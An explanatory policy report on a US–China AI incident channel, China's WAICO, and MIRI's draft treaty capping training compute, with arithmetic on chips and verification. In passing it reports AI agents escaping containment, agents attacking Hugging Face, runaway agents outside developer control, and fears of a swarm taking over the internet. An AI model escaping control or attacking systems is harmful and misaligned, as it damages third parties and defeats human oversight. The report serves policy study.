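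Some news reports said the meeting achieved more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase in its headline from a television interview in which Trump said that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails, but it records Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Both leaders apparently favoured guardrails, but no official text commits them to any.

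The other possible result concerns weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement far more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes. An air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile, for example, makes a military decision but does not launch a major operation. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

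Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends the idea to conventional forces, where it would matter more often and be harder to check.

### What an incident channel needs

The best precedent for the channel is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other country. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant and Sweden began asking questions. Governments adopted the Convention that September, and China and the United States later joined.

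A working channel needs a definition of what to report, a deadline, named recipients and a duty to respond. The Convention addresses all four, although its deadline is vague.

| | The 1986 Convention | The US–China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Reportable incident** | An accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | Undefined; Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents |
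| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | None; Bessent wants "prompt" warnings |
| **Recipients** | Affected states and the IAEA, through contacts available at all hours | Not public |
| **Duty to respond** | The reporting state must answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable | Not public |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The official accounts of the meeting do not explain this either. The governments may have settled some of these details privately. A confidential list of telephone numbers would work, but a secret definition of a reportable incident would be worse because companies could not know what to report to their own governments.

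The hardest part is defining an incident. Nuclear accidents can be judged by whether radioactive material crosses a border, but that test doesn't suit AI agents, which can cross dozens of borders in a second while doing something as harmless as reading web pages. A definition that depends on damage, like the EU's, can miss serious break-ins, but one that counted every unauthorised access would soon give officials too many alerts to notice the important ones.

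One solution would be to have two levels of reporting. A government would send an urgent alert if an AI system developed in its country was out of its developer's control and still active, or if the other side could mistake what the system had done for a deliberate attack. It would report all other incidents in a monthly summary. July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have called for an urgent alert if the target had been a Chinese company, while a contained escape that touched no outside system could wait for the monthly summary.

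The governments also have to decide whether the channel covers military systems. The 1986 Convention makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, but the five original nuclear powers said they would report them. Neither September statement mentions an exception for military AI, but it is hard to imagine either army reporting a malfunctioning drone swarm to the other.

The deadline has to be much shorter than "forthwith" has sometimes meant in practice, and it depends on how soon a developer tells its own government. California's AI law gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give companies between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, though these rules were not written for runaway AI agents. If the channel required a warning within six hours,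 the US would need a rule with a shorter deadline than California's.

It matters who receives an alert, because the people who understand an incident are rarely the ones who answer diplomatic calls. An alert about a spreading AI agent has to reach someone who can block network traffic and someone who can tell a general that an apparent attack on a power station may be an accident.

The bilateral channel excludes all other countries. If an American AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the September agreement would not require the United States to tell the Barbadian government. The nuclear Convention requires countries to notify every affected country that is party to it, and the IAEA informs its other members.

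The older hotlines between the United States and China impose no **duty to respond**. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls would help to form that habit and show whether each side answers.

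### When silence looks like guilt

The main benefit of a channel would be to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Researchers at CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warn that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a message could help. Suppose American officials find an AI agent from China inside a hospital network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe China would report 90 per cent of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of attacks. If China sends a message claiming an accident, the chance that the intrusion was one rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If no message arrives, the chance falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent.

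A channel that both sides trust makes silence more alarming. Governments don't always know about their companies' accidents, which makes that alarm less useful. The European Union learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and a Chinese developer might hide an embarrassing failure from Beijing. China's government would then stay silent because it knew nothing, and American officials would take its silence as a sign of guilt. To reduce this risk, each side needs a right to ask the other "Is this yours?" and a duty to answer that question within hours, even if only to say that it is investigating.

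The nuclear Convention has the same weakness, since it depends on honest reports and sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia, but no government admitted an accident. An AI incident could be even harder to detect or trace, because its victims may not notice it or may be unable to tell whose model was responsible.

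Even a perfect incident channel would do little about the race between the two countries. In the two-state example, each state needs to know whether the other is strict with its developers, and an accident report is only weak evidence of that. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help more, because it might lead the two sides to agree on what "strict" means.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

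China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and held the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and ten African countries, but not the United States. At least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

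The most specific description of WAICO's work comes from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet countries, six of which joined WAICO. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as wider cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, better access to AI, and safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

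WAICO is therefore mainly a development organisation that may also help to set standards. Its main functions do not include inspections like the IAEA's, audits like ICAO's or even an incident channel. "Harmonising" standards also does not require deciding how safe a model must be. If Laos and Kazakhstan used different tests for medical chatbots, WAICO could persuade them to adopt the same test, so that a developer needed to run it only once, and still let each country choose its own pass mark.

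That could change if its members wanted more. When China first proposed the organisation, a senior foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Governments could then copy these into law. China's influence over the guidelines will depend on the voting rules and on who pays the staff. A secretariat in Shanghai that relied mostly on Chinese money would find it hard to criticise a Chinese company.

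WAICO could also influence international standards without issuing any of its own. Its members could agree on positions before they vote in SC 42, the international AI standards committee, and a large enough group could block drafts it disliked. Only WAICO members that also participate in SC 42 could do this, and they would have to agree with each other, though Brazil and Russia often disagree.

### Global rules or technical talks?

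Trump says he objects to international rules because they would hold AI back. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). In the same speech he called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Bessent adds a security argument, telling his interviewer that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use.

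The security argument is stronger against some rules than others. A limit that only American companies obeyed would shrink their lead, and it would be difficult to check whether Chinese companies obeyed it. A shared duty to report runaway agents would barely reduce that lead, which may be why the administration accepted the channel while rejecting the rest.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators instead say that Washington sought the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the launch of WAICO. The timing counts against WAICO as a motive, since the two presidents had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before the ceremony in Shanghai. A simpler account of American interests is that the United States has most of the leading AI computing power, so it has the most to lose from any limit on its use.

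China presents its preference for multilateral bodies as a matter of fairness. Xi said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country but a "symphony of global collaboration", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China backed UN oversight in the Security Council for similar reasons. Many developing countries want cheaper access to AI and a say in its rules, and WAICO offers them both. WAICO also serves China's interests. Outlook Business regards it as a test of whether Beijing can turn its economic weight into lasting influence over the rules. Support for open-source AI would also bring users and goodwill abroad to the many Chinese companies that publish their models.

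The two governments also seem to want different things from their talks. In 2024, China treated AI as one more subject that could steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side treated it as a specialised national security matter. Chinese officials have also raised a specific safety concern, asking whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint. Their question is reasonable after July's attack on Hugging Face.

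Several researchers in both countries think the talks should stay narrow and technical. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides share methods for dealing with a short list of model risks. Limits on releasing models would come later, if at all, after smaller steps had rebuilt some trust. Disputes over export controls would have a separate forum. Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, because neither government gains from it, and addressing cyberattacks and biological weapons first.

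Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, base their design partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces meet to prevent accidents at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A 20-month gap would be far more damaging for AI, because several generations of models might appear in that time.

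Recent events give some support to keeping AI safety separate from chip restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. If he had made that coordination depend on access to chips, there might have been nothing to discuss.

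Technical talks are also limited because some of the most useful information is the most dangerous to share. American experts could explain how they test whether a model can find flaws in software, but a detailed explanation would include the flaws. They could more safely compare how they keep testers' agents from reaching the internet, since that would not reveal what a model can do. This precaution failed in several laboratories in 2026.

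## Proposals for a treaty body that limits frontier AI

The US–China incident channel leaves both countries free to train whatever models they like. Under several other proposals, an international body would hold every state to a fixed limit. The most detailed is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) bases the treaty on the premise that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it.

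An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two recent appeals are better known than either draft but less specific. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models.

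| | MIRI's draft treaty | Red-lines call | Amodei's slowdown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | The United States and China, through a joint council | Governments, in an agreement they have yet to negotiate | Companies and democratic governments first, then a wider group that includes China |
| **How exact is it?** | Numerical limits on training compute | "Clear and verifiable" lines, which governments would choose | A slower pace, with time to make each model safe |
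| **Who checks, and with what access?** | Inspectors inside data centres, and national intelligence agencies | Left to governments | Outside evaluators with the access of an employee |
| **What follows a failure?** | Sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" | Depends on laws and agreements that nobody has written yet |

### What MIRI's draft would forbid

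Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three limits on training compute:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**, nobody may train a new model.
- **Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP**, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the treaty. People have already downloaded many such models, so a treaty can't stop their use, but large modifications still take many chips.
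- **Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP**, a developer needs permission and may use only approved training methods.

The first limit is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP common in national rules and a tenth of the EU's threshold. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required its members to scrap dozens of large warships.

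This treaty would ban the model that Ruritania's developer planned to sell in the EU, which uses 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the developer instead wanted to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, it would first have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the plan in writing. The treaty's technical body could then monitor the training, halt it if the model showed worrying abilities, and test the finished model.

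The draft also requires states to register their chips. Any cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to find these clusters and list every chip in them, and must update the list at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

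The most unusual part restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so officials could plausibly interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They admit that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

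### Who decides, and what follows a breach

A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both countries would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This would be much faster than asking every member to consent.

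Other members could recommend amendments, but the council could adopt amendments without their consent. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a vote on a new limit passes only with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

The council's rules also weaken **challenge inspections**, which are urgent visits to suspicious sites. Both countries must agree to each one, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to keep spying on each other, which would partly make up for blocked inspections, and a refusal would look suspicious. Copying the chemical weapons rule would still be better.

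A country suspected of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member should normally try sanctions first, and must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. These actions could also target countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

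### Red lines and a slower pace

A red line could describe a system's behaviour instead of computing power. For example, governments might agree that no developer may release a system able to copy itself onto other people's computers. Such a line specifies a safety outcome and addresses the danger much more directly than a compute limit does. However, it needs a reliable test, and the AI safety institutes have not yet agreed on how to interpret the results of far simpler tests. A compute limit is easier to check but forbids many harmless models.

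The red-lines call was for an agreement by the end of 2026. Neither the Paris declaration, the Bridgetown summit nor the US–China statements produced one, so governments will almost certainly miss that deadline.

The campaign for a slowdown has since gained more support inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Semafor reported. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted the government to back an international framework because slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

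Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators who can watch how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The US government might have to waive competition law to allow this, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) explains.
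3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. This step is the easiest because evaluators can report a dangerous project without having any power to stop it.

Amodei disagrees with MIRI. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI's role in building its successors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Anthropic's lead is a good reason to have a public body set the pace, but a weaker reason to reject the slowdown itself.

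### How many chips a limit covers

The number of chips needed to break a limit largely determines how hard the limit is to enforce. Suppose a chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and a developer keeps it 40 per cent busy. In a day of 86,400 seconds it does

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. The last column below assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

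| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts, as much as a large town's homes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts, like a large supermarket |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (MIRI's permission rule) | 3 | 4 kilowatts, like an electric oven and hob |

A lower limit means inspectors must watch many more sites. A hidden stock of 29,000 chips is enough for one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or for 100 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at different sites. Suppose a country has 10 sites with at least 29,000 chips, 100 with at least 2,900, and 1,000 with at least 290. Under MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to watch all 1,000. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, or one for every 50 of these sites.

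This is why the draft requires owners to register and consolidate anything above 16 chips. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. Either way, a secret project would need more chips or years of computing.

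### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Better algorithms undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 290 chips to train in 100 days today would need 32 after two years and 11 after three, so an unregistered group of 16 chips could train it in the same time before the end of the third year. To keep the model out of reach for three years, the treaty body would have to cut its limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to less than 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

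Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another advance of that size would cut the number of chips needed from 290 to about 40 as soon as developers adopted it.

The research ban is meant to prevent this. If it slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, the 16-chip line would last about 16 years instead of less than three. That would still be shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last.

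A speed limit has a similar problem if it covers only compute. The draft cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grew 12- to 15-fold. If a treaty limited compute growth to a doubling each year but did not restrict research, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

### How inspectors could check a limit

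josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that a country can use alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. A government can buy satellite images without asking anyone, but it can't put inspectors in a foreign data centre without permission. The five main methods complement each other:

| Method | What it can detect | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
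|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | New chips that go missing between factory and data centre | Moderately: companies reveal their customers | Could start soon for new chips; weaker for those already sold |
| Power and satellite data | Large undeclared data centres | Barely: nobody enters the site | In use now for the largest sites |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips and, with more access, forbidden training | Very: foreigners may see code and data | Counting chips is feasible now; checking their work needs more research |
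| Features built into chips | A chip's location, or the kind of work it does | Moderately to very, if outsiders can switch chips off | Two to five years for versions that resist a capable state |
| Reports by insiders | Secret projects, false declarations and banned research | Little on site, but governments may see it as spying | Legal protection could start quickly; trust would take longer |

Supply records are promising because so few companies make the key parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, and records of new chips provide little information about where the old ones went. Taiwan's status also complicates matters, though it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT, under an arrangement with the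 United States and the IAEA.

Satellites and power data are best at detecting big sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. These methods would therefore suit a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP much better than MIRI's limit. They also can't distinguish a banned training run from a chatbot answering customers.

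Inspectors can check what an operator's chips have done by having the operator declare the work, then rerunning a random sample to see whether they get the same result. If the operator has lied about 5 per cent of its jobs and inspectors rerun 60, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so a small sample is enough to expose fairly modest cheating. This method only covers chips that the inspectors know about. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. This would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training moves far more data between chips, at least with 2025's methods.

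Features built into the chips could eventually replace some of these visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the estimate that this would take two to five years, but they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years of states locating them. Until such features are secure, the draft would require inspectors to stay on site or the chips to be switched off.

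Insiders are the best source of information on research because satellites can detect little of it. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. This would probably work better in countries where people can leave freely. Amodei's embedded evaluators have a similar view of a company's work without risking their careers. But Anthropic's evaluators come from METR, an American organisation, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept their word. The draft avoids this problem by using inspectors from both countries.

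No single detection method has to be very good. If five independent methods each had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). That is above the 32 per cent that deters cheating in Gan's model of two AI powers. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government that hides a site well may defeat several at once. A 59 per cent chance of missing the project is also alarming if one success could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that a government which understood this danger would have nothing to gain from cheating. If so, the treaty would be most reliable among governments that already share MIRI's fears.

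### Could enforcement start a war?

Bombing a data centre could start the kind of conflict that a treaty should prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out, and that the draft limits attacks to what is necessary and proportionate. Under the draft, members would also promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

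That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, and a member that had just lost a data centre might not keep it. The attacking state would also judge the evidence on its own, because the council reviews an attack only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto any finding against itself. Requiring both countries to approve an attack in advance would be safer, though slower.

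The threat of military strikes is least credible against the two countries that matter most, because neither could bomb the other without risking nuclear war. Each would hold back mainly because it knows that if it resumed the race, the other would too. Strikes on smaller countries are more plausible, but Iran's case suggests that they can leave inspectors knowing less than before.

### Power, benefits and the wrong measure

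A body that tracks chips and researchers could also help governments control their people. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but it is less persuasive for countries outside the council, which would give up control of their AI industries to two rivals.

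The treaty would also delay any benefits of more capable models. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Scher and colleagues respond that people could keep using existing models and building specialised ones, with exceptions to the limits for uses such as medicine.

This disagreement is more about whether developers can reduce the danger than about how large it is. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. But he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and that an extra year or two would help greatly because today's models are finally capable enough for researchers to learn from them how such systems go wrong. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone will solve the problem while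 racing. If they are right, a slowdown only postpones the disaster. But a halt lasting decades would lead to many deaths for little gain if Amodei is right.

Compute is also a crude measure of danger. A small model trained on certain biological data could be more harmful than a large one trained without it. Like national regulators, Scher and colleagues use compute only as a proxy for capabilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. Their proposed technical body would test the medium-sized models it approved and adjust the limits if those models turned out to be too capable.

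Events since publication have weakened this reply. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. Amodei now reports that AI's ability to build its successors is the main reason for faster progress. If so, a treaty would also have to control what people do with finished models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify.

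### Would the United States and China sign?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling, or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. This objection is a bigger problem for Amodei's proposal than for MIRI's, because Amodei wants to slow down while preserving America's lead and its restrictions on chip exports. MIRI's limit would apply equally to both countries, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback. China is therefore more likely to accept MIRI's proposal than Amodei's, but the United States is less likely to, and Trump opposes international rules on AI.

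Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes this in arguing that the AI race cannot slow down, partly because there is too little time to build a verification system. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, but governments could start with the largest data centres, which they can already find, and add smaller ones as their methods improved.

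Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest working towards a treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. Public opinion may help, since 64 per cent of Americans said in an October 2026 poll, cited by josefely, that AI was developing too fast. MIRI's list of early measures included a hotline between American and Chinese officials, which the two governments agreed to set up ten months later. Other early measures include sharing the locations of large data centres and jointly developing tests for biological weapons risks, neither of which would require limiting training.
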